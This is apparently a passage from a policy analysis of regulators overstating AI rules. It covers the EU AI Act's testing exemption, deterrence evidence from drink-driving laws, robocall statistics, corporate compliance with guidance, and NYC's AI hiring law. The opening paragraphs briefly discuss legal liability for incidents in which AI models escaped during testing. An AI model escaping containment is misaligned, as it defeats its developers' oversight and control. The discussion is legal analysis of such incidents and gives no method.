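The exemption for testing ends when a model goes on the market. Companies keep testing models after release, and if a model was already on the market when it escaped, its testing was not exempt. Different incidents may have involved different models, so the exemption could cover only some of them.

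The strongest answer is Article 55, which requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. That wording makes little sense if the Act covers nothing that happens during development. The companies could reply that Article 2 limits the whole Act, so Article 55 covers only the further development of models already on the market. The Commission answers this in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which don't bind a court either. They treat everything from a model's main training run onwards as part of one model's life, so an unreleased version of a model already on sale could still be covered.

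According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, which suggests that officials favour the argument from Article 55. I think that argument is likely to work for models already on the market or close versions of them. For a new model that nobody outside the company had used, the case for the exemption looks strong. That would be awkward for a law meant to cover the riskiest systems, since a company's most capable model is often one it has not released.

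Both companies signed the safety chapter of the code of practice, so the Commission can also compare their conduct with what they promised there. The Commission asked whether the breaches had affected any organisation in the EU. Such an effect would make its case easier to justify to the public, though not necessarily in law. If it opens proceedings and decides to impose a fine, it must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The company can then challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

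## Whether overstated rules deter harm

An announcement that overstates a rule may still deter people from harming others. Research on drink-driving laws suggests that fear of being caught can deter people well for months or even a few years, then wears off as they learn how rarely anyone is caught. Nobody has shown whether the FCC's 2024 announcement about AI voices had even a short-lived effect.

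### The expected penalty

Deterrence theory, which goes back to the eighteenth-century jurist Cesare Beccaria, holds that people weigh what they gain from breaking a law against the punishment they expect. In the simplest version, the expected punishment is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. People act on the chance they perceive, which can be far from the real one, so an overstated announcement can deter them by making punishment seem more likely.

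A robocaller who makes 10,000 AI-voice calls without consent risks $5 million in statutory damages. If headlines lead the caller to believe that the chance of having to pay is 2%, the expected penalty is $100,000, and a campaign that would earn $20,000 isn't worth running. If the caller later learns that the chance is 0.1%, the expected penalty drops to $5,000 and the campaign becomes profitable, although the law hasn't changed. Both probabilities are illustrative, because nobody has measured what robocallers believe.

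The more evidence the caller's first belief counts for, the more slowly the caller learns. Suppose the caller starts by putting the chance of a penalty at 2% and gives that estimate as much weight as evidence from *s* past campaigns. After *n* more campaigns without a penalty, a caller who follows Bayes' rule (with a beta distribution as the starting belief) will put the chance at 2% × *s* ÷ (*s* + *n*).

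| Unpunished campaigns since the announcement | Expected penalty if the belief was worth 1 campaign | Expected penalty if it was worth 50 campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100,000 (2%) | $100,000 (2%) |
| 1 | $50,000 (1%) | $98,000 (1.96%) |
| 4 | $20,000 (0.4%) | $92,600 (1.85%) |
| 19 | $5,000 (0.1%) | $72,500 (1.45%) |

The caller in the last column would need 950 unpunished campaigns to fall to 0.1%. A caller who has only read a headline is probably closer to the middle column, and one who has watched competitors go bankrupt is closer to the last.

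A caller too scared to run any campaigns has to learn by watching others, which is slower. It also takes time to be sure that a campaign has gone unpunished, because the FCC has four years to act on an intentional robocall violation, according to its *Report to Congress on Robocalls* (2025).

The model also assumes that the caller can pay. For someone with $50,000 to lose, a 2% chance of a $5 million judgment costs about $1,000 in expectation, plus whatever they would pay to avoid bankruptcy. The Congressional Research Service's *Combating Robocalls and Robotexts* (2026) describes a company that had helped send billions of illegal robocalls and agreed in 2024 to a $10 million penalty, which the government suspended because the company had no money.

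### Britain's breathalyser law

The best evidence on publicity that overstates enforcement comes from Britain's Road Safety Act of 1967. From 9 October that year it was an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. Police could demand a breath test after an accident or a traffic offence, or if they suspected the driver had been drinking. The main punishment, a one-year driving ban, dated from 1962, so the Act mostly changed the chance of conviction rather than the penalty.

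Ross, Campbell and Glass (1970), in *Determining the social effects of a legal reform*, examined the Act with an interrupted time series. Researchers using this method collect figures over a long period before and after a change and look for a break at the date of the change. A researcher who compared only one year with the next could mistake bad weather, chance or an existing trend for an effect of the law.

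*Deterrence of the Drinking Driver*, by the sociologist H. Laurence Ross (1981), reports that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by 66% between September and October 1967, after correction for the season. They hardly changed during weekday commuting hours, when few drivers have been drinking. Safer roads or a milder autumn should have reduced casualties in both periods. People were driving as many miles and buying as much alcohol as before, but the share of drivers who admitted to drinking and driving fell from 60% to 48%.

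The effect then faded. Deaths between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. fell from 28.3% of all road deaths in the year before the Act to 21.3% in the year after it, but rose to 26.2% by 1972–73. Among drivers killed in crashes, the share above the legal alcohol limit fell from 32% in 1967 to 20% in 1968, then rose to 33% by 1973.

Ross's explanation is that drivers had greatly overestimated the chance of a test. The government had spent £350,000 on publicity, and newspapers covered the Act for years, partly because courts kept finding loopholes. One court ruled that the police could not test a man who had reached home while they were chasing him, because he was no longer a driver. But the police gave about 70,000 breath tests in 1970, roughly one for every two million miles driven. Los Angeles County, with an eighth of the population, gave 93,000. As drivers went home from the pub untested, they lowered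 their estimate.

Ross admits that some of this is guesswork, because nobody surveyed what drivers thought the risk was. Officials suggested that people were simply drinking more in the 1970s. Ross replied that drivers had separated drinking from driving in 1967 without drinking less, so they could have kept doing so. Heavier drinking may still have played a part, because the share of dead drivers over the limit reached 38% in 1975, well above where it had started, and a fading scare can't explain that excess.

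The British case differs from the AI cases because the government described the Act accurately. The Act did make those drivers guilty, but they overestimated how strictly it was enforced. A company's lawyer can find a mismatch between a headline and a ruling in an afternoon, but drivers needed years to find out how rarely the police tested anyone.

### When publicity and enforcement come apart

Ross studied something close to an experiment run by the chief constable of Cheshire, in north-west England, in 1975. For one week in July, without publicity, officers breath-tested every driver they dealt with at night over a crash or a traffic offence. They gave 284 tests, against 31 in the same period a year earlier, but serious crashes didn't fall. The chief constable repeated the exercise for most of September. This time the public found out, motoring clubs protested, and serious crashes fell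 significantly. This is only weak evidence that publicity caused the fall, because the July trial was short and Cheshire's numbers were small.

New Zealand passed a similar law in 1969 and prosecuted drivers at about three times the British rate. Its publicity stressed social values and made little attempt to frighten people. Paul Hurst, who evaluated the law, found no clear effect. Ross read the same figures more favourably, pointing to a 6% fall in fatal crashes, but conceded that this could be chance. A 1984 telephone survey of drivers' beliefs in two counties outside Washington, D.C., found that drivers thought enforcement was heavier with a well-publicised programme than with a larger number of unpublicised arrests.

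Publicity about harsh penalties does much less. Chicago's judges made a widely publicized announcement that they would jail drunk drivers, and a time-series study of traffic deaths there, *Jail Sentences for Driving While Intoxicated in Chicago*, is subtitled "a judicial policy that failed". Ross concluded from this and similar cases that raising the penalty alone doesn't reduce drink-driving. When the chance of getting caught is very low, people can dismiss almost any penalty, and police and courts may quietly stop applying one they find too harsh. The uncollected $6 million fine against the consultant behind the fake Biden call may therefore do little to deter others.

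Scotland lowered its drink-drive limit in 2014, but enforcement was weak. In an account published by the Institute of Alcohol Studies (2021), researchers report that the public became more hostile to drink-driving but didn't drink less or use their cars less. The University of Bath's *None for the road* reports that collisions didn't fall either, and attributes this to weak policing and the lack of cheaper or more plentiful taxis and buses.

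### Effects that lasted

Ross surveyed drink-driving laws and campaigns in about a dozen countries and found no case of a permanent deterrent effect. *Deterrence of Drinking and Driving in France* (Ross, McCleary and Epperlein, 1982) likewise found that crashes fell notably after a 1978 French law, but only temporarily.

Police crackdowns have a similar record. A 1990 review collected 18 case studies of sudden increases in police presence or in the threat of arrest. Fifteen showed an initial deterrent effect, but only two of those showed a long-term one, and in some places the effect shrank while the extra police were still there. In five cases, though, crime stayed down after the crackdown ended, and in two of these it stayed down for longer than the crackdown had lasted. People who can't tell whether the police are still watching may keep behaving as if they are. That would favour short,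 unpredictable periods of real enforcement over a single well-publicised announcement.

American motorcycle helmet laws kept working for as long as they were in force. Ross cites government figures showing that deaths per motorcycle fell as states adopted the laws and rose again after 27 states repealed or weakened them in the late 1970s. In four states that repealed their laws, helmet use dropped from nearly 100% to about half. Police can easily see when a rider has no helmet, so the laws did not depend on riders overestimating their risk of being caught. An AI voice on a private phone call is much harder for police to detect.

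A law can also change behaviour slowly, by changing what people think is decent. *Drinking-Driving Compliance in Great Britain*, a later review of the 1967 Act, found circumstantial signs of better compliance in the long run, but couldn't trace them directly to the Act. If the Act did change behaviour in this way, the early scare may have helped to start the change. However, the Scottish result shows that attitudes can change without behaviour changing.

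### Robocalls and voice scams since February 2024

Nobody publishes a count of AI-voice robocalls, so the nearest substitutes are estimates of all robocalls and counts of complaints. YouMail, which has a call-blocking app, estimates the total number of robocalls each month, and Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* gives YouMail's annual figures. The FTC figures below come from the agency's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025). They run from October to September, so the 2024 figure includes four months before the ruling. The FCC figures cover calendar years.

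| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated robocalls | 50–55 billion | 50–55 billion | 52.8 billion | 52.5 billion |
| Robocall complaints to the FTC | 1,844,210 | 1,157,748 | 1,099,229 | 1,601,611 |
| FCC complaints about artificial or recorded voices, autodialled calls and junk faxes | 39,436 | 31,042 | 33,137 | No figure yet |

None of these rows has a drop after the ruling like the one in Britain after October 1967. Robocall complaints to the FTC were falling before the ruling and rose by 46% in the first full fiscal year after it. Complaints about live callers, whom the ruling didn't affect, also rose that year, but by much less.

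Robocall volume did fall later. YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports that Americans received 48.7 billion robocalls in the twelve months to June 2026, the lowest twelve-month total since November 2022. ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one-year high in July* (2026) reports that volume then rose to 4.35 billion calls in July, 49% of them telemarketing or suspected scams. The decline is hard to credit to the announcement because it began more than a year afterward.

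Loss figures start too late to show whether overstated rules deter harm, because the FBI first counted AI-related fraud separately in its report for 2025. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* gives totals of 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, about 4% of all internet crime losses reported to the bureau. Scams that cloned the voice of a relative in distress, the kind the FCC had in mind, accounted for just over $5 million. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", since victims often don't report fraud and may not know that AI was involved. That is probably most true of voice cloning, which works only if the victim is fooled. But even if real losses from distress calls were twenty times higher, they would be a small part of the total.

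### Why before and after aren't enough

Too much else changed in 2024 and 2025 for a simple comparison to isolate what the FCC's announcement did.

Some of the fall in complaints came from other enforcement and regulation. The FCC adopted new rules on withdrawing consent in the same month as the AI ruling, and from September 2024 it required mobile companies to block certain texts. The FTC credits its cases against internet phone companies for part of the long fall in complaints, and notes that all the major phone companies now offer call-blocking tools.

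YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.7 Billion Robocalls in November* (2024) attributes some of the robocall volume in autumn 2024 to the election. Voice cloning was also getting cheaper and better, so AI calls might have multiplied after the February 2024 ruling even if it had deterred many people.

Complaints are an especially awkward measure, because an announcement can change how many people complain. Someone who reads that AI robocalls are illegal has a new reason to report one. Counting methods also shift. The trade site Commsrisk noticed that the FCC changed its way of reporting complaints between its 2023 and 2024 reports to Congress, so anyone comparing the two editions would find changes that never happened. (The FCC figures in the table all come from the 2025 edition.)

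To study the 2024 announcement properly, researchers would need recordings of robocalls from 2023 onwards, for instance from unused phone numbers set up to answer them. They could sort the recordings into AI voices and recorded human voices, then check whether AI calls changed abruptly in February 2024 while the others did not. Calls with recorded human voices could serve as the comparison, as commuting hours did for Ross, because everyone already knew that the law covered them. Callers might switch from AI to recorded human voices, though, which would exaggerate the effect on AI calls and hide that total harm was the same.

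An experiment could test the wording itself. Phone companies that carry voice calls must register their anti-robocall plans in an FCC database, and an industry group traces suspicious calls to their source. The FCC could randomly divide the registered companies into three groups. The first would receive a customer notice worded like the 2024 headline, the second a customer notice stating the consent rule and the number of penalties collected, and the third no notice for a year. Researchers would count the AI calls traced to each group and survey customers before and afterwards about their perceived risk of a penalty. Ross complained in 1981 that evaluators almost never asked about perceived risk.

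Any difference between the first two groups would measure the added effect of overstatement, and tracking it monthly would show whether that effect fades. The experiment would miss callers who change phone companies, and the agency might reasonably refuse to send a notice it knew to be misleading.

### Lawful firms and fraudsters

Which people change their behaviour may matter more than how much behaviour changes on average, because the people most likely to obey a rule they saw in a headline were already doing the least harm.

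A bank or a pharmacy chain has a known address, money to lose, and lawyers who send it alerts. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FCC Requires Consent for AI-Generated Cloned Voice Calls* (2024) warned clients that the ruling brought a "tangible risk" of more class actions, and said businesses would probably extend their consent forms to cover AI. If such a company faced a hypothetical 20% chance of a lawsuit over 10,000 unconsented calls, its expected damages would be $1 million, so it would have reason to be careful even without an exaggerated headline. The firm doubted that the ruling would protect people from voice cloning, since the statute works only if someone enforces it.

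Someone who clones a grandchild's voice to steal money is already committing fraud, which can bring years in prison. If that doesn't deter them, a ruling about consent under the TCPA is unlikely to. Scammers often ignore the national Do Not Call list as well. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 90% of robocalls seem to start in the United States, but that a large share of illegal ones, perhaps most, come from abroad, where American agencies can rarely reach the callers.

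Fraudsters who follow the news can find out how little the government collects. The FCC referred nine robocall fines to the Justice Department between January 2018 and November 2023, and the department actively pursued two. The Congressional Research Service writes that the department "recovered" $9.9 million from an Idaho man in 2024, but the FCC told Congress that neither it nor the Attorney General collected any penalty for illegal robocalls that year. The most likely explanation is that the department won a judgment but hadn't been paid. Americans received 52.8 billion robocalls in 2024, and the FCC issued one final fine under the robocall and caller ID laws that year, against Kramer.

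Between the two are callers who resemble Ross's drivers: small telemarketers and sellers of sales leads who work in the United States, can be found, and cut corners when they think it's safe. A frightening headline could plausibly deter them for a while, but they also have the best chance to learn that the threat was overstated, because they run many campaigns and know others who do. The case for such headlines depends heavily on how many of the harmful AI calls come from this group, which no one has measured.

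## How overstated rules change what companies do

An overstated announcement about AI rules can mislead honest companies too. They may do more than the law requires, do less because they expect a deadline or rule to be dropped, or spend money complying with the wrong duty.

### Too much, too little, or the wrong duty

After the FCC's February 2024 ruling, a pharmacy chain could lawfully keep using an AI voice to remind patients about prescriptions if they had agreed to automated calls. Managers who read only the headline might have cancelled the service, which would have cost money and protected nobody. Overcompliance like this leaves little evidence because people don't sue over calls they never receive. There is a clearer record of AT&T and Verizon paying FCC fines that they had no duty to pay.

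Companies do too little when an announcement makes a rule sound weaker or closer to repeal than it is. In December 2025, several headlines reported that President Trump had blocked state AI laws. On 1 January 2026, amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act took effect. They require employers to give notice about their use of AI and prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). A Chicago employer that used AI in hiring, believed the headlines and stopped preparing could have started the year in breach.

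Acting on an announced change before it becomes law is a risk that sometimes works out, as it did for any company that stopped preparing for the EU's high-risk AI rules in November 2025, when the delay was only a proposal.

Whether betting on a delay makes sense depends on how much the company would gain from one. Suppose that preparing costs €400,000, and that a company that waits will lose another €200,000 on rushed work if the delay doesn't happen. If a delay only lets it spend the €400,000 sixteen months later, it might save €40,000 in financing costs. Waiting then makes sense only if the chance of a delay is above 200 ÷ (200 + 40), or about 83%.

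A company launching a product in autumn 2026 that it never plans to redesign could save €400,000 by waiting to comply, because the proposed delay would exempt that product. If the delay isn't adopted, waiting would cost the company €200,000. It should therefore wait if the chance of adoption is above 200 ÷ (200 + 400), or 33%. These amounts are invented, but a headline that reports a proposed delay as settled pushes companies to act as if the delay were certain.

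The third distortion is spending on the wrong duty. After the FCC's headline, a telemarketer might have replaced its AI voice with recordings of an actor. That would have cost money without reducing its liability, because the TCPA restricts both kinds of voice. The company would have done better to spend the money checking who had given or withdrawn consent.

### Why companies follow guidance they could ignore

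In *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Parrillo studied why companies follow documents that have no legal force. He interviewed 135 people between September 2016 and July 2017, most of them for 60 to 90 minutes. About 48% worked in industry, 26% were career agency officials, 19% came from non-profit groups and unions, and 7% had other roles. Of the 100 who worked outside the agencies, 58 were former agency officials.

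Parrillo began with contacts at the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements to agency procedure, and asked each interviewee for more names. This method is good for finding well-informed people, but it can't show what share of companies behave in a particular way. The interviews covered eight areas of regulation, not including telecommunications, and nearly half the interviewees were experts on either the EPA or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

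The pressure to follow guidance is greatest when a company needs the agency's approval. A drug maker may spend $100 million on studies before it learns whether the FDA will accept them, so it designs them around the agency's guidance. One former senior FDA official said the rules for getting a drug approved were to find out what the FDA wants, then "do it and don't argue". The risk of delay adds to the pressure, because a competitor may reach the market sooner.

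Companies feel less pressure to follow an agency's guidance when they already have the approval they need. Pesticide makers follow EPA guidance closely before the agency registers a product, but an EPA official said that once the product is registered, they can reply "thanks, we're not interested." A paper mill can argue with the EPA more freely than a carmaker can, because the mill's old permit stays valid while the agency considers the new one.

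An ongoing relationship with a regulator has a similar effect. Bank regulation is so complicated that every bank will eventually break some rule, and banks want their examiners to forgive honest mistakes. A former senior Federal Reserve official therefore advised banks never to tell an examiner that a document was "only guidance".

Several interviewees who knew the FDA well thought that companies overestimated the risk of retaliation, but companies act on what they believe. Their willingness to comply has limits, though. One interviewee with experience in consumer finance thought a bank would give up a business worth $10 million or $20 million to keep its regulator happy, but might resist if the business were worth $100 million.

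Compliance staff add to the pressure on a company to follow announcements. Many of them are not lawyers, and their job is to find out what the agency wants and see that colleagues do it. An attorney who lectured a group of healthcare compliance officers found them surprised that anyone would question whether an agency had followed the right procedure. An announcement can therefore become company policy before a lawyer compares it with the legal text.

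The last reason is fear of enforcement, which Parrillo divides into four parts: the chance that the agency notices, the cost of the proceedings whatever the result, the chance of losing, and the penalty. Even a small chance of a penalty matters if it can close the business. Sacred Heart Hospital in Chicago closed in 2013 after the government excluded it from federal health programmes.

Publicity is costly mainly when a company has harmed the people it does business with. In the share-price studies that Parrillo reviews, accounting fraud cases cost companies far more than the penalties and damages that followed, while in environmental cases share prices fell only by about the amount the companies later paid.

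Scores of interviewees gave reasons for following guidance, but only four mentioned that judges might defer to it. The Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision may therefore have changed companies' behaviour less than their chances in court.

Parrillo's findings also complicate Robert Anthony's view that agencies often mean to coerce companies with guidance. Parrillo agrees that the pressure is real but attributes most of it to the approvals, inspections and penalties that Congress created rather than to officials' bad faith. If that is right, a disclaimer in the guidance will do little to relieve the pressure on a company that depends on the agency.

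### When companies take no notice

Where these reasons are weak, companies often ignore guidance. John Newquist, who spent 29 years at the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), said the average construction company or manufacturer followed OSHA's guidance "not at all". An employer could expect an inspection about once a century, and officials at the advocacy group Public Citizen said fines were often between $3,000 and $5,000. Newquist and others thought large companies with safety specialists paid more attention.

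The FTC had similar trouble with companies that charged people for false promises to settle their debts. David Vladeck, a former head of its consumer protection bureau, said the agency had to prove each violation separately. It sued about 25 of these companies while many others carried on. The others stopped only after the agency completed a legislative rule that let it bring cases quickly. Parrillo's account of the FTC relies heavily on this one interview, but it fits what other people said about lenders outside the banking system, who often "hope the agency will never find them".

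Some of the fear companies feel comes from their own advisers. Celeste Monforton, a former OSHA analyst, said that trade associations and defence lawyers raised the prospect of an inspector "on every doorstep" to justify their existence. Baruch Fellner, a lawyer who led industry challenges to OSHA, described their motives much more kindly but agreed that the lawyer often approached the employer first. Advisers may exaggerate an AI rule in the same way, even when the agency has described it accurately.

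### Which of these reasons apply to AI

The table applies Parrillo's four reasons to companies affected by AI rules. These are inferences from the study, whose interviews ended years before most AI rules existed.

| Reason to follow guidance | Large AI developers | Banks and medical device makers using AI | Ordinary employers using AI | Telemarketers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needing approval | Weak for releasing models, stronger for government contracts | Strong | Weak | Weak |
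| Continuing relations | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |
| Compliance staff | Strong | Strong | Varies with size | Weak in small firms |
| Fear of enforcement | Growing in the EU | Strong | Usually weak | Mostly from private lawsuits |

Large AI developers resemble banks more than drug makers. They don't generally need a licence to release a model, but there are few of them and they deal with the same officials repeatedly. That helps explain why companies sign voluntary documents such as the EU code of practice. Meta's refusal to sign fits the interviewee's point about the $100 million business, since a company may resist guidance that affects its main products. This doesn't establish Meta's reasons.

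Vladeck described small makers of phone apps who wanted to obey the law but didn't know it, and he thought the FTC should focus on informing them. A start-up without a lawyer may know an AI rule only from a headline, so an overstatement could mislead it more than it would mislead Google.

For companies that use AI, existing regulators probably matter more than announcements about AI. A bank might drop a useful credit-scoring tool because of a sentence in a speech, while a restaurant might ignore a binding law on software that screens job applicants.

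Telemarketers don't need the FCC's approval and have good reason to avoid its attention. Private lawsuits under the TCPA partly make up for this, but only against callers with money. The phone companies that carry the calls are much easier to influence because they depend on the FCC to stay in business, as Lingo's case showed. An FCC announcement may therefore change what phone companies do even if callers ignore it.

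### A binding law that employers could ignore

Employers have widely ignored New York City's Local Law 144, although it is binding and carries penalties. The law forbids employers to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions without an independent bias audit from the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023.

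New York City can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day under its AI hiring law, so a single violation that lasted a year could cost $547,500. But the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool alone, gives its output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer can decide that it does none of these and publish nothing.

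In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues studied the law's early results. Student investigators checked 391 employers and found that few had published an audit. Outsiders could not tell whether the rest were breaking the law or had decided that it did not apply to them, which the researchers called "null compliance". *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) also attributes the law's limited effect to employers' discretion over whether they are covered.

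In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective" in an audit covering July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper summarises the audit's main findings.

- Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 helpline about hiring tools never reached the department, which relied on complaints to find violations.
- The department had reviewed 32 employers' published bias audits and found one problem. The auditors looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems.
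- Its staff had not used the department's own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

If the reviews covered only published audits, as DLA Piper's account suggests, they would have missed any employer that published nothing. Employers that tried to comply faced more scrutiny than those that ignored the law.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It agreed to route complaints properly, train staff, write down its procedures and, where appropriate, ask employers to demonstrate their tools. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt told employers to prepare for stronger enforcement.

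The department became more aggressive in 2026, at first mostly on subjects other than Local Law 144. Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the FTC, became the department's commissioner in January. By April the department had sued a delivery platform over workers' pay and won a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees. None of the cases in Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) was about Local Law 144.

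In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described the city as building a more concrete strategy on AI. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research division, and an interest in algorithmic decisions. The firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. An employer that safely ignored the law in 2024 may not be able to do so in 2027.

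### An audit that can miss the problem

Even employers that obey Local Law 144 may spend money on the wrong kind of audit. The audit compares groups using an impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. The city's example appears to combine data from different jobs and even different employers. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* criticizes this because employment standards already assess unequal effects job by job.

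An invented employer shows why this matters.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Office | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Both combined | 60 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 1.0 |

Women are half as likely as men to get through for the warehouse job, and men are half as likely as women to get through for the office job, but these differences cancel out and the combined figures show equality. Under the four-fifths rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, and the ratio for each job is 0.5. An employer that took the combined result as proof that its tool was fair would still face legal risk after paying for an audit.

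### How common the distortions are

Parrillo's interviews and the New York audit help explain how companies react to rules, but neither measures what companies spent or saved after the EU delay or Trump's December 2025 order, so they don't show how large each distortion was. A survey could measure this by asking the same companies for their AI compliance budgets before and after each event. It would also have to ask why a budget changed, because a company might spend less after finishing the work.

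Surveys of compliance spending are likely to find overspending more easily than underspending. A firm that sells compliance software gains if readers think their competitors are spending more, and it may survey its own customers, who have already decided to spend. A university has less to gain from the answer, but companies may be reluctant to tell anyone that they have stopped preparing for a law still in force.

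Law firms' alerts call for the same caution. DLA Piper reasonably forecast a "new phase of stringent enforcement" in New York, and the department has since become tougher in general. But the firm's alert also suggested that employers consider paying outside lawyers to review their audits.

### When doing more than required is worth it

Doing more than the law requires can be a good use of money when the risk is real. Since 1995, the EPA has promised lower penalties to companies that audit themselves and report their own violations. The EPA isn't legally bound to keep that promise, and companies aren't required to take part. Parrillo cites a study of the years 1993 to 2003 which found that companies with internal audits had better environmental records than otherwise similar companies. The study may not fully account for the possibility that better-run companies were more likely to set up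 audits.

The same reasoning applies to AI. An employer that calculates impact ratios for each job goes beyond the city's example and may find discrimination it would otherwise overlook. That extra work reduces a real risk, as does getting signed consent for sales calls nationwide. The pharmacy that cancels its lawful reminder calls reduces no legal risk, and some of its patients may miss a prescription.

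An agency can also encourage useful extra effort without exaggerating the law. The FDA used non-binding guidance to persuade antibiotic makers to change their claims about promoting growth in farm animals, a change that should help slow the spread of drug-resistant bacteria. The companies cooperated partly because they expected a binding rule to follow and partly because they needed the FDA's goodwill on other products. Anonymous robocallers have neither reason to cooperate with an FCC announcement.

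## What overstatement costs a regulator, and how to word an accurate announcement

If a regulator announces a ban with wide exceptions, or a fine it never collects, people may take its next announcement less seriously. Studies of other kinds of warnings suggest that this happens, but nobody has shown that overstating AI rules has made the public trust an agency less.

### How false warnings spoil true ones

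When an agency exaggerates some of its warnings, people who can't tell which ones are genuine discount them all. Suppose complying with a rule costs a company $30,000 and ignoring a genuine warning costs it $100,000. A company that thinks nine in ten of the agency's warnings are genuine expects to lose $90,000 by ignoring one, so it complies. If it thinks only two in ten are genuine, it expects to lose $20,000 and ignores them all, including the genuine ones.

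The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found a similar effect with tornado warnings. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009) compared parts of the United States with different false alarm rates between 1986 and 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. Unlike people who hear a tornado warning, those who receive a regulator's warning can ask a lawyer whether it is genuine, but small firms and members of the public rarely do.

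The evidence that overstatement harms regulators is mostly anecdotal. In *Adverse Publicity by Administrative Agencies* (1973), the law professor Gellhorn describes an FDA warning about Stokely-Van Camp green beans that turned out to be harmless. The mistake cost the company millions of dollars and, in Gellhorn's judgement, somewhat reduced the FDA's credibility.

An agency can also lose its audience by issuing too many accurate warnings. In the early 1970s the federal road safety agency publicised car defects constantly and gave minor and serious ones about the same prominence. Gellhorn suggested that "notice saturation" was one reason drivers paid little attention, though they may also have thought that unsafe cars were inevitable. The FTC issued a press release with every formal complaint of a certain type, and reporters ignored many of the releases, including warnings about flammable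 fabrics.

Political scientists treat reputation as a source of an agency's power. Daniel Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* (2010) traces much of the FDA's influence over drug makers to what doctors, companies and the press believed about its competence. An agency whose influence depends on its reputation has good reason to guard its credibility, although a reputation built over decades can probably survive one bad headline.

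### The case for bold warnings

The law professor Tim Wu makes the best-known defence of bold warnings in *Agency Threats* (2011). When an industry is changing quickly, an agency that writes a binding rule may lock in a mistake for years. If it does nothing, companies settle the industry's habits without any public say. Wu recommends that officials instead use speeches, warning letters or meetings to tell companies which behaviour will bring enforcement or new rules. AI is an obvious candidate for such threats because it is changing quickly. Wu thinks they are much harder to justify in settled industries, where the facts are clearer.

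One of Wu's examples is a 2004 speech in which Michael Powell, then chairman of the FCC, told broadband companies to respect four "Internet Freedoms", although no rule required them to. The following year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small phone company accused of blocking internet calls. Within a month the company signed a consent decree and agreed to pay $15,000.

Brito (2014), in *“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law*, replies that Wu offers a false choice, because an agency can also hold workshops or open a formal inquiry to find out the facts. Brito also sees a contradiction in calling threats cheap. If companies can safely ignore a threat, there is little point in making it, and if they obey it, a mistaken threat does as much damage as a mistaken rule. Mistakes are most likely where the facts are unclear, which is where Wu wants agencies to use threats.

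Wu says an agency can usually retract a threat that proves unnecessary. Brito expects regulators to resist doing so because they want to protect their reputations. Concern for credibility may therefore lead an agency to carry out a bad threat just to avoid looking weak or inconsistent.

*Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (Cortez, 2014) argues that regulatory threats become outdated. The FDA relied on informal warnings when computers first entered medical devices and left them in place for decades while the technology changed. The FCC, by contrast, followed its internet threats with enforcement and binding rules, so Cortez recommends using threats only briefly before moving to something enforceable. The FCC's record only partly supports this approach. In 2010 a court threw out its action against Comcast because the agency had no authority over the company's internet service, and the FCC adopted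 binding rules only later that year.

Brito's correction of another of Wu's examples supports Cortez on the order of events. In 2009 the FTC took action against four manufacturers over clothing falsely sold as bamboo. It wrote to 78 retailers the next January, when they had a recent reason to believe its warning. Wu had reversed the order, writing that the letters led to enforcement.

Even if Wu is right, that doesn't justify overstating the law. An official can truthfully say that an agency will investigate a practice, or wants a rule against it, without claiming that the practice is already illegal. In February 2024, the FCC could have accurately warned callers that it would pursue AI-voice robocalls made without consent, because it had the power to do so.

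A better reply to the credibility argument is that some threats work for years without being carried out. In March 2026 FCC Chairman Brendan Carr wrote that broadcasters airing "hoaxes" would lose their licences unless they changed course. Commissioner Anna Gomez compared the threat to the sword of Damocles, whose value is "that it hangs, not that it drops". The Technology Policy Institute's *Time for Broadcasters to Call the FCC’s Bluff*, by the former FCC official Jon Nuechterlein, argues that the courts would probably reject revoking licences on these grounds, yet no broadcaster had sued.

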